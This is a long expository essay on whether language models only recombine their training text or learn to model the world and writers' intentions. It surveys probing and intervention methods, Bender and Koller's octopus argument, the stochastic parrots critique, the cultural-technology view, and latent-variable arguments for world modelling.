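# Do language models reproduce human writing or model the world and intentions behind it?

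## What the dispute is about and what a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It learns to predict text by training on websites, books, articles and computer code, mostly written by people. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what the network learns from this training. The reflection view holds that a model's output only recombines what is in its training corpus (the text it learned from). The process view holds that a model that predicts text well comes to model whatever produced the text, including the world and the writers' minds.

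Suppose someone asks a model what Charles Dickens meant by the ending of *Great Expectations*. In his first version, the hero, Pip, sees Estella only briefly, after she has remarried. The novelist Edward Bulwer-Lytton found this too sad, so Dickens wrote another ending, in which the two meet unattached in the ruins of a house they knew as children, and Pip sees "no shadow of another parting from her". This leaves open whether they marry. The model could answer by repeating what critics have written. Angus Calder wondered whether Pip means only that he failed to foresee a parting that did come, while other critics think the couple stay together for good. The model could instead infer what Dickens intended from how the novel treats Pip's illusions and from Dickens's situation, with a friend pressing him and a weekly magazine to sell.

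A model could produce the same paragraph by reproducing human writing or by modeling the world and intentions behind it. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models read fiction. A model might repeat a good reading from analysis already online, so the study used 25 unpublished stories from nine writers, who judged the models' summaries. GPT-4, the best of the three models and now long superseded, got top marks for interpretation on 56% of its summaries. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026), 55 participants chose a question and then wrote a short text answering it, by hand, in a classroom. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the true question out of three about 76% of the time, against 60% for human raters. A classifier working from word frequencies did little better than guessing. An answer contains strong clues to its question, so the task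 requires only modest inference about the writer's intention, but the model can't have remembered the pairing from its training data.

A model might capture three things, and people who argue about "understanding" often don't say which they mean. The first is the wording of the text and the claims people made in it, such as Calder's reading. The second is the world the text describes, whether that is an invented house or the real tides of the Thames. The third is the states of mind that produced the text, such as what Dickens wanted readers to believe about Pip and Estella, or which question a student had in mind. A model might track the world fairly well and still rely only on other people's wording for a writer's intentions. Latent states are facts that shape a text without appearing in it, such as a belief, an aim or the position on a game board.

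In this dispute, "generative" means modelling the process that generated the text and does not refer to the product category "generative AI". "Reflective" means mirroring and does not imply that a model examines itself.

### Next-token prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

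P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A language model might rate "be" the most probable token after "To be or not to", an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026). In training, the penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "be", the loss is about 0.1 when the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability was 0.1. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights, which set the strength of its connections, to lower the loss, and repeats this across the corpus. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it and runs again on the longer text.

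The average loss over a text also gives a rough idea of how familiar the text is to the model. Researchers often convert it into perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. Subbiah and colleagues used perplexity to check that their unpublished stories were new to the models. A small Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which means it gave the right token a probability of about 77% (as a geometric average) and had more or less memorized the chapter. On the unpublished stories, its perplexity ranged from 9.2 to 21.6, which corresponds to probabilities of roughly 11% down to 5%.

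Hamlet's line is an easy case, because a model need only have seen it before. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reject the deflationary view that every case is ultimately like this. On that view, the model has in effect counted how often "The best pet is a" precedes "dog" and how often it precedes "cat", and has done the same for everything else on an enormous scale. One of their reasons for rejecting it is that we can infer little from the training objective about how a network meets it. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of arguing that a model can't reason because developers trained it to predict tokens and so that is all it does. The same argument would imply that animals do nothing but leave offspring, since natural selection shaped them for that.

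The training objective allows a network to learn a model of the world but doesn't guarantee that it will, since the network might reach a low loss through some mixture of memory and shortcuts. Researchers have to examine the network after training to find out which it learned.

### Base models and post-training

A base model is a network trained only to predict the next token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on later stages of training, explains that such a model continues a user's text rather than answering it. Given the question about Dickens, it may continue with a second exam question or the rest of a forum post. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, compares a small base model with an instruction-tuned one, and the base model treats the instruction as a passage to complete.

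Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference tuning uses people's choices between answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict those choices, and developers use its scores to adjust the language model. For tasks with checkable results, a program can replace human judgement by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct or software passes its tests, and training favours the responses that succeed.

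Few developers publish all of this in detail. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) does so for six models, including their data. The team trained the largest model, which has 375 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and then, with the same objective, on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated data. Next came reinforcement learning in five areas, including search and tool use, with a verifier scoring each outcome. A final round of fine-tuning on demonstrations filled the remaining gaps.

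About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data in this recipe are synthetic, or generated by software, so the corpus is only approximately "what people wrote." The recipe also adds instruction-following examples and records of AI agents at work, in chat format, well before post-training begins, so the model does not learn from human writing alone before it learns to behave like an assistant. Anyone who treats a base model from 2026 as a pure imitator of people ought to check its training data.

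### How researchers test claims about a model's insides

A language model turns each token of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer of the network updates that list, mixing in information from other tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. To claim that a model represents a board position or a writer's mood is to claim that some pattern in the activations stands for that position or mood.

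Millière and Buckner set two conditions for such a claim. The pattern must reliably carry information about the thing (the information condition), and the model must rely on that information, so that altering the pattern changes the output in a way that makes sense (the use condition).

Their example is subject–verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that goes by the nearest noun will prefer "is", while one that has picked out the subject will prefer "are". Modern models are good at this, but a correct verb doesn't show how the model chose it. One hypothesis is that the model represents whether the subject is singular or plural. To test the information condition, researchers label the subjects of a set of sentences as singular or plural, record the model's activations at some layer, and train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the labels from the activations alone.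 If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information. To test the use condition, researchers remove the information about number, change as little else as possible, and check whether the verbs stop agreeing.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, ran this experiment on BERT, an older model that fills in masked words and so is not a next-token predictor. Their probe learned a direction θ in the space of activations along which singular and plural separate. To erase number from an activation vector r, they subtracted the part of r that lies along θ:

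r′ = r − (θ·r / ‖θ‖²) θ

The researchers then trained a new probe on what remained of BERT's representations, erased its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could detect number. BERT got worse at agreement as more information about number was removed. The experiment also showed roughly where that information moves from the noun to the verb. Erasing number at the noun hurt agreement up to the eighth of BERT's twelve layers, while erasing it at the verb's position hurt agreement only after the ninth.

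Newer work applies causal interventions more widely. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers agreement and two other constructions across fifteen languages, though not every language has all three. Chinese, for example, has no number agreement.

Lasri and colleagues also found that a probe could detect information BERT hardly used. The probe, trained on nouns and verbs together, identified grammatical number almost perfectly. When they erased what it had found at the verb's position, BERT still chose verbs about as well as before.

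So a successful probe proves little by itself. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds further reasons for caution, reviewing evidence that classifiers can decode a good deal even from random features and that a probe's score may reflect the probe more than the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which introduced the erasing test, describes a check in which Hewitt and Liang gave words arbitrary labels and trained a probe to predict them. Probes often do well because the activations identify each word, so the probe can memorize its label.

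Another warning comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparently significant brain responses because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. Similarly, a probe on the activations of a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing, predicted with non-trivial accuracy whether sentences from the film site IMDb were positive or negative. The obvious remedy is to run every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well, and to count only the difference between the two results as evidence of what the network has learned.

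This matters more for states of mind than for grammar. An angry person's text contains angry words, so a probe that detects anger from the activations may be detecting only what it could have detected from the words. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a flexible enough probe can recover any property computable from the input, so its accuracy is uninformative without a baseline. A linear probe's failure is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the probe couldn't find the property where the researchers looked.

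Interventions are better evidence, but they can still mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which causal methods also produced plausible explanations of random networks. Networks tend to have several pathways that can each do the same job, so disabling one may change nothing even if the model was using it.

The kind of change researchers make also matters. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a pattern inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively exploits the pattern. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because pushing a pattern far outside its ordinary range shows that it can steer the output.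 Erasing number from BERT showed that the model's ordinary performance had depended on it, which is closer to what the use condition requires.

Even a pattern that passes both tests might be just a link in a causal chain rather than a representation. A representation can be wrong about something, and Millière and Buckner think that explaining this requires a theory of what the pattern is for, usually based on the training that selected it. Given such a theory, they suggest a further check, using a sentence with a singular subject for which the model wrongly chooses a plural verb. If the probe reads "plural" from the activations, researchers can shift the pattern to "singular". If the model then chooses the right verb, the original mistake was probably a misrepresentation.

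Probing works well for grammatical number because anyone can label a sentence's subject. To probe for a latent state, researchers have to get the true value from somewhere other than the text. For a board game, they can get it from the rules. Creanga and Dinu got it by having people record their questions before writing. For Dickens, researchers have only the novel, some letters and the critics, and a probe trained on the critics' labels would detect what critics think.

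## The case that language models reflect the text they were trained on

People in several fields hold some version of the reflection view, and not all of them mean it as a criticism. Some linguists argue that nobody can learn what words mean from words alone. The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries about societies that take advice from a record of their own past. A group of social scientists compares models to libraries and markets, partly as praise. One AI researcher agrees that models capture only text and thinks there is nothing beyond text to capture.

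### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the argument about meaning its best-known form. (NLU is natural language understanding.) They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning, for them, is a relation between forms and something outside language, namely the communicative intents that people use those forms to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

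E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents. M is the set of all pairs (e, i) such that people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding e means recovering i from it.

Recovering a speaker's intent takes more than knowing the dictionary definitions of the words. In an example that Bender and Koller borrow from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the listener has to work out from the situation that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside a coat. What a speaker intends to convey can also be false, since a speaker can lie or be wrong. On this definition of understanding, a reader understands the ending of *Great Expectations* by recovering what Dickens was trying to convey.

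In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is good at statistics, and in time he learns to predict B's replies. He also notices that some words appear in similar contexts and can often replace each other. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B.

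O can handle small talk, which mostly serves a social purpose and only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how B's attempt went. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B often answered similar-looking messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, though Bender and Koller think she alone gives the reply its meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. A useful answer requires connecting words to objects and reasoning about them. O can't do that, so A would discover that she wasn't talking to B if she had time.

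Bender and Koller conclude that O learned a reflection of what A and B meant, not the meaning relation itself. They think more eavesdropping wouldn't help, because people always have new things to say about a changing world, so O would have to memorize infinitely many replies. The claim about memorization is weak, because a learner that generalizes doesn't need a stored reply for every message, and Bender and Koller already allow O to generalize across words.

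Proponents of this view also appeal to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a person in the room spoke to them but not when they heard a recording. These findings are decent evidence about children, but little evidence about what a very different learner could extract from trillions of words.

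Bender and Koller give two narrower thought experiments that make the argument easier to check. In one, a model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and then must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. In the other, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample runs, and then must execute a program. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They accept that both tests look ridiculous but say that is the point, because the training data lacks what the model would need.

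Some of the meaning of Java, as Bender and Koller define it, is in the text of Java code. Colleagues pointed out to them that GitHub is full of unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller reply that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognize and interpret those tests. But a next-token predictor doesn't need to be equipped this way. If the text gives a function and an input, and the next token is the result, then predicting that token means producing the output.

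*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) shows that in an idealized language where each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a learner can reproduce the language's meaning from statements about which expressions are equal. If the value can change with context, the paper proves that this may be impossible for any algorithm. Expressions throughout natural languages depend on context, as the photographer's Napoleon shows, so the proof supports part of Bender and Koller's claim.

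Their paper also contains predictions about real models. They put the bear problem to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and one of its completions recommended punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. Current assistants do far better, but a model could give A a good answer by retrieving what somebody once wrote, since the web is full of advice about bears, whereas O had never read any.

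Arithmetic is a better test. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" five times. It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They argued that the problem was beyond any "pure" language model, one that learns only by predicting strings. That prediction proved wrong the same year, when Brown, Mann and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that GPT-3, a base model, added two-digit numbers without error when its prompt included some worked examples. It got about 80% of three-digit additions right, and almost none of the three-digit sums they searched for appeared in its training data.

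Bender and Koller chose arithmetic as an example because they thought it required interpreting language into an outside world. A defender could reasonably reply that arithmetic is only form, a matter of shuffling digits, but this conflicts with Bender and Koller's reason for choosing it. They treat translation similarly. They admit that very accurate translation by models that learned from separate, unmatched texts in each language would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If every success is explained this way, the claim that models don't learn meaning follows from the definition, and no experiment can count against it.

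### What it takes for a word to mean something

Some philosophical replies dispute the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning always requires reference to something outside language. They favour conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts. For example, no perpetual motion machine exists, but people understand the phrase because they know that such a machine would run forever without fuel and that physics rules it out. O could learn both facts from the messages on the cable if A and B discussed physics.

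This reply works well for terms like "perpetual motion machine" and "justice". It works less well for "coconut", because competent use of that word includes being able to pick out the right object. It also doesn't address communicative intent. A model might capture how every word in *Great Expectations* relates to every other and still have no evidence of why Dickens chose those words for the ending.

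Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that words have to connect to the world but draw on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam to argue that a model may inherit the connection. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other people in his community could tell the difference. Kripke argued that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of uses going back to whoever first gave the name. The words in a training corpus have histories of this kind. So even if O couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of fruit, his word "coconut" might still refer to coconuts.

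A language model's words might not refer to anything, because Kripke thought that each new speaker must intend to use a name as the previous one did, and nobody has settled whether a language model has anything that amounts to such an intention. Referring to something in this way also takes little knowledge of it, and Putnam learned nothing about elms by referring to them. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, O's words in the octopus argument are not cut off from the world, but a model could fully meet their conditions for reference and still only recombine other people's sentences.

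### What the "stochastic parrots" paper claimed

The reflection view's slogan, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means governed by probability. Most of the paper concerns other matters, such as the energy that training consumes and the way web text over-represents some people's views. The parrot appears in a discussion of why readers take a model's output to be meaningful, which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about which forms tend to go together but no reference to meaning.

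Their explanation is that readers supply the meaning. When people read, they form a rough idea of the writer, including what the writer believes and shares with them, and they do this out of habit even when there is no writer. In one of the paper's examples, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police read the fluent translation, assumed he meant it, and arrested him.

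Bender and colleagues' claim allows for new and coherent-looking text. Stitching can produce new sequences, and how much models copy has to be measured, as discussed later. The paper reprints a series of GPT-3 answers about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, that stays on topic throughout. Bender and colleagues ran no new experiment on understanding, and relied on Bender and Koller's argument and earlier studies of BERT. In one of those studies, Niven and Kao found that BERT's impressive score on a test of reasoning about arguments fell to chance when the test included altered versions with one part negated, because BERT had been relying on telltale words. This is good evidence about BERT, but not necessarily about other language models.

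"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" claims that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine cannot share them. This may be a good reason to deny intent. But it describes only the training data, so using it to deny that the network contains a model of the world commits the redescription fallacy.

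The slogan's meaning has since moved far from what the paper said. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the critique fails on some readings and holds on others, and that the confusion persists because nobody defined it clearly. The post also notes that Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper under a pseudonym, now distinguishes language models from "AI systems", which she doesn't consider stochastic parrots. A chatbot that searches the web and runs code would presumably count as an AI system.

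Bender has hardly changed her position. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview with her and her co-author on a book against AI hype, she maintained that models manipulate only form and that readers infer intentions automatically. She repeated in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that people imagine a mind behind the text and that no such mind exists.

In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender went further and said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, the toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. Taken literally, this means that models are no more accurate than guessing, which is false. Gemini did far better than that in Creanga and Dinu's classroom experiment. Bender may mean only that nothing in the training aims at truth,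 so true sentences are a by-product of producing likely ones. Accuracy scores can't refute that, but "chance" is the wrong word for it, because a by-product can be very reliable.

Much of Bender's recent argument is about vocabulary. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to words such as "reasoning" and "recognize" for what these systems do, and hold that even a flawless performance wouldn't make a system intelligent. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who named a piece of their program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. This is good advice, but it leaves open the possibility that someone will succeed, which Bender and Inie seem unwilling to allow.

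### The mirror

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor focuses more on what people see in a model's output than on the meanings of words. She compares training data to light, the trained model to a polished surface and the output to a reflection. A mirror shows a face without producing a second one, and in her view a model can likewise show the marks of human thought without thinking.

A mirror also shows only what light reaches, and Vallor stresses that models learn only from what people recorded and digitized, which leaves out most of what anyone has thought or felt. A model asked about *Great Expectations* can draw on published critics, but not on the far larger number of readers who never recorded their thoughts about the book. Models can also exaggerate patterns in their training text, as a mirror can magnify or distort what it reflects. Bender and colleagues give the example of the phrase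 "women doctors", which assumes that a doctor is normally a man, and they expect models to reproduce and even amplify such patterns.

A language model extends the patterns of the past, but Vallor thinks that people facing new problems, such as climate change, need to change in ways the record doesn't yet show. Her main worry is that if they hand their judgement to such systems, they will get their old habits back and those habits will seem authoritative.

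Comparing a language model to a mirror understates what the model can work out, because a mirror can't generalize. Astronomers predict eclipses using data from the past. If a model has picked up the regularities behind its data, it can also be right about cases that nobody recorded, as GPT-3 was about sums.

The moral argument doesn't depend on that. Even a perfect model of how people have lived wouldn't settle how they ought to live from now on, and nothing a network does with the existing record would fill the gaps in it. Parts of Vallor's view can also be tested. Researchers can check whether models favour majority opinions over minority ones, or do worse on the concerns of people who write little online. A model could have both of these biases and still represent physics very well.

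### Models as cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think it is a mistake to frame the debate around whether models are intelligent agents. They instead compare models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others gathered. A market price, their clearest example, compresses a huge number of facts about supply and demand into one figure that buyers can act on without knowing those facts. Similarly, they describe large models as "lossy JPEGs" of their training data, after the image format that saves space by discarding detail.

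On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. The chatbot's personality is seen as a convenience, like a character in a story. Farrell and colleagues trace chatbots back to characters like Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

Shalizi, a statistician, calls the position "Gopnikism" on his blog (CRS 2025) and describes models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". He and Farrell developed the position in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They add that someone with access to the model and the corpus can trace an output to particular source texts and their authors. They cite Grosse, Bae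 and colleagues (2023), who estimated which training passages had most influenced a given output. For larger models, the influential passages tended to share a theme with the output rather than its wording, so tracing an output often leads to people who wrote about something similar rather than to anyone who wrote the answer.

Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, draws her part of the argument from the study of children. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish passing on what others know from finding out what is true. Finding out what is true means solving an inverse problem, in which the learner works backwards from data to the world that caused it, as the visual system works back from a flat pattern of light to solid objects. Children do this by looking, poking and trying things. Yiu and colleagues think that language models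 mostly pass on what other people have found out in this way.

In one test of the cultural view, children, adults and language models were asked how to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a teapot and a stove. People and texts associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven and adults usually chose the teapot. The language models chose it less reliably, though they were nearly as good as people at saying which objects belong together. The cultural view predicts this pattern. But the better models still chose the teapot fairly often, so the result shows a difference of degree, and it concerns models from 2023.

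Farrell and colleagues predict more generally that models will be most accurate in situations that are common in their data and least accurate in rare or new ones. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) report an example in *Embers of Autoregression*. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher, which takes the same steps whatever the message. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

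A system that leans on familiar text would show this bias, but a person reading bad handwriting would show a similar one, since it makes sense to rely on what people usually write when the evidence is unclear. The cipher result counts against GPT-4 mainly because the evidence was perfectly clear and GPT-4 still relied on what was likely.

Most of the objections to the octopus argument don't undermine the cultural view, because it doesn't assume that models have no internal representation of the world. Prices carry information about harvests to people who have never seen a farm, and a lossy summary of human writing could likewise preserve much of the world's structure. Farrell and colleagues say that models abstract "subtle and nonobvious patterns" from text. They also accept that an artificial system could in principle find things out for itself, since human brains do. Their bolder claim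 is that making models bigger will never turn them into agents, but this doesn't cover the extensive trial-and-error training that developers now add.

### Language as nothing but text

Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, accepts nearly everything critics say about what models learn from, but doesn't see it as a defect. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as the totality of what people say and write. Mańczak thought that linguists who treat language as a system of signs or a faculty of the mind had mistaken their own analysis for the thing they were analysing.

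Mańczak explained language mainly by frequency of use. Latin *ambulare*, "to walk", wore down into French *aller* and Italian *andare* because people used it constantly, while a rarer use of the same verb, for the gait of a horse, kept a more regular form in French *ambler*. He saw grammatical rules as just patterns frequent enough to cover large classes of words. He also held that an analysis of language is only as good as the language one can build from it, much as chemists confirm what water consists of by making it from hydrogen and oxygen. Borchmann thinks that language models pass this test and that Noam Chomsky's theories of grammar never did.

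He argues that people define most words using other words, so to use "justice" correctly, a model needs only its relations to words such as "law", "fairness" and "crime". He cites Piantadosi and Hill, with "king of San Francisco" as an example of a phrase that has meaning but refers to no one. He adds that people use calculators even though calculators don't know what 1 + 2 truly means.

But Mańczak also said that a few words can't get their meaning from other words without circularity, so speakers have to take them as given, like axioms. Bender and Koller would ask how a model acquires these axioms, and Borchmann has no real answer except to deny that it matters. It may not matter for writing a fluent paragraph, but it matters a great deal for the question of what Dickens intended, because his intention isn't part of the totality of what anyone said or wrote.

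Defining language as text also supports a weaker conclusion than Borchmann suggests. The definition implies that a model of language is a model of text, but a network that models text could still contain other things, just as a good model of tide tables could include the moon.

### The argument underneath

The critics start from different concerns, but the claim that models can only reflect their corpus rests on an argument that one can set out in four lines:

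1. A language model learns only from text.
2. Text leaves out the world it describes and the intentions of the people who wrote it.
3. A system can't learn what its training data leaves out.
4. Therefore a language model learns only patterns in text, and its output can only reflect them.

The first line was roughly true of the base models of 2020. Bender and Koller limit their argument to such models and say it doesn't apply to systems that also learn from pictures or from labelled examples of which sentences follow from others. Post-training adds ratings and test results, so the line as written is false for today's assistants, though this doesn't settle how much difference the extra training makes.

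The argument works only if "leaves out" means one thing in its second line and another in its third. If text leaves out whatever it doesn't state, the third line is false, because learners regularly pick up what their data doesn't state. GPT-3, for example, learned to do sums it had never seen. If text leaves out only what it gives no evidence about, the third line is true, but the second is very hard to believe. People write what they write partly because of how the world is and what they want, so their writing is evidence of both. Bender and Koller partly concede this when they call what O learned a "reflection" of A's and B's intents.

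Linguists have had a similar dispute about grammar. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe an argument they call the String Statistics Strawman. On this argument, language is a system for generating sentences from underlying structures, and Chomsky argued in 1957 that the statistics of strings can't capture such a system. Language models are statistical models of strings, so on this argument they don't model language.

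Chomsky was talking about models that predict each word from the few before it. Futrell and Mahowald compare citing those models today to citing the Wright brothers' early flights as proof that jets can't cross the Atlantic. Children learn language from sounds, but nobody concludes from this that they can represent only sounds.

Futrell and Mahowald also cite evidence that the text alone doesn't determine what a network learns. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a shortcut based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their networks learned the rule based on sentence structure. Futrell and Mahowald don't claim that models handle grammar as people do, and they grant that a model's analysis of a sentence can be wrong.

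This shows that a statistical system need not be shallow. It isn't evidence against Bender and Koller's octopus argument, though, because they count grammar as form and agree that models learn it.

A better version of the octopus argument allows that text contains evidence. If people in two different worlds would write exactly the same text, a learner cannot tell from any amount of it which world it is in. The octopus might work out that there are two kinds of fruit but not which one is the coconut, and with only a little small talk to learn from, he might never find out. But people write that coconuts have hard shells and float and that mangos bruise, and they write about shells, floating and bruises in thousands of other contexts. Each of these makes it harder to swap "coconut" and "mango" and keep everything else consistent.

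How much ambiguity remains after training on trillions of words depends on the corpus and the fact in question, and for some facts a lot must remain. Dickens could have written the same last line of *Great Expectations* whether he wanted readers to believe that Pip and Estella marry or to wonder whether they do.

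## The case that predicting text requires modelling what produced it

Writing is evidence about the world and what writers want, and on the process view, training pushes a network to use that evidence. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the view its best-known wording in March 2023, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind that token. He accepted that prediction is statistics, but said that a network has to understand what produces the statistics of human writing to compress them. People behave as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he believed a network could deduce all of these from next-token prediction.

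Patel had asked whether a system that learns to predict people could ever outperform them. Sutskever thought it could, to a decent degree. He argued that a user could ask what a person of great insight would do, and a good enough network could extrapolate the answer from data about ordinary people, even if no such person exists. This goes further than the claim that predicting text requires understanding the reality that produced it, because the training text would contain nothing written by the imagined person.

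Sutskever offered an intuition, not a proof. Probability theory supplies a good part of the missing argument.

### How a hidden cause helps with prediction

Suppose that 80% of the reviewers on a book site are sincere and publishers pay the other 20%. The reviews don't mention this, so the type of reviewer is a latent state, z. The best possible prediction of what comes next averages over the types, weighting each by its probability given the text so far:

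p(next | text) = Σ p(next | text, z) · p(z | text)

The sum runs over the possible values of z. Suppose 20% of reviews are paid, and the word "masterpiece" appears in 60% of paid reviews and 10% of sincere ones. Out of 1,000 reviews, 120 paid ones and 80 sincere ones will contain it, so the word raises the chance that the reviewer is paid from 20% to 60%.

Now suppose that a sales link follows in 2% of sincere reviews and 50% of paid ones, whether or not they contain "masterpiece". Before reading anything, the best estimate of the chance of a link is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 11.6%. After "masterpiece", it is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 30.8%. A model that ignored the word and always predicted 11.6% would have an average loss of about 0.36 on the link, against 0.32 for one that used the word. Training reduces loss, so it favours the model that uses the word.

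The equation holds for the best prediction whatever method produces it, so it doesn't show that a network computes the sum. A network could store the fact that links follow "masterpiece" 30.8% of the time and predict just as accurately without representing the reviewer.

That shortcut takes much more storage as the number of clues grows. With twenty telltale words, each present or absent, a lookup table needs more than a million rows. A network that estimates whether the reviewer was paid only has to keep track of the odds. These start at 1 to 4 in favour of "paid". The word "masterpiece" is six times as common in paid reviews, so seeing it raises the odds to 6 to 4. If the clues are independent of one another among paid reviews and among unpaid ones, each further clue multiplies the odds by its own ratio. The same odds also help to predict the link, the lack of complaints and anything else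 that payment affects.

The argument for the process view depends on networks' limited capacity as well as on probability. A network can't store every combination of clues in a huge corpus, and tracking the causes of text is often the way to reach a low loss with the least capacity.

The same reasoning applies to events as well as people. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that text is full of events, actions and their consequences. Predicting whichever of these comes last can mean working out what an action leads to, which action explains a change, or what somebody will do next.

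### Writers as latent states

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) applied this reasoning to the people who wrote a corpus. He claimed that a model predicting text sometimes infers an approximate and partial representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation sometimes affects what the model writes next, as a person's state of mind affects what the person writes.

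Andreas describes writing with a standard model from the philosophy of action. A person has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces an utterance U:

(B, D) ~ p_agent

I ~ p_intention(· | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(· | I)

The sign "~" means that the item on the left is a random sample from the distribution on the right. A corpus contains only the utterances. One of his examples begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe rutabagas are sentient, so a model can't predict the rest well by recalling how the sentence usually ends. It needs some representation of what else a person with that belief would think.

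Andreas tried the idea on an encyclopedia from an invented world, in which each article is a list of ten propositions by a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote which. A linear probe on the network's activations halfway through an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it wrote that type's propositions 89% of the time. The network had learned to keep to one author within an article, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself.

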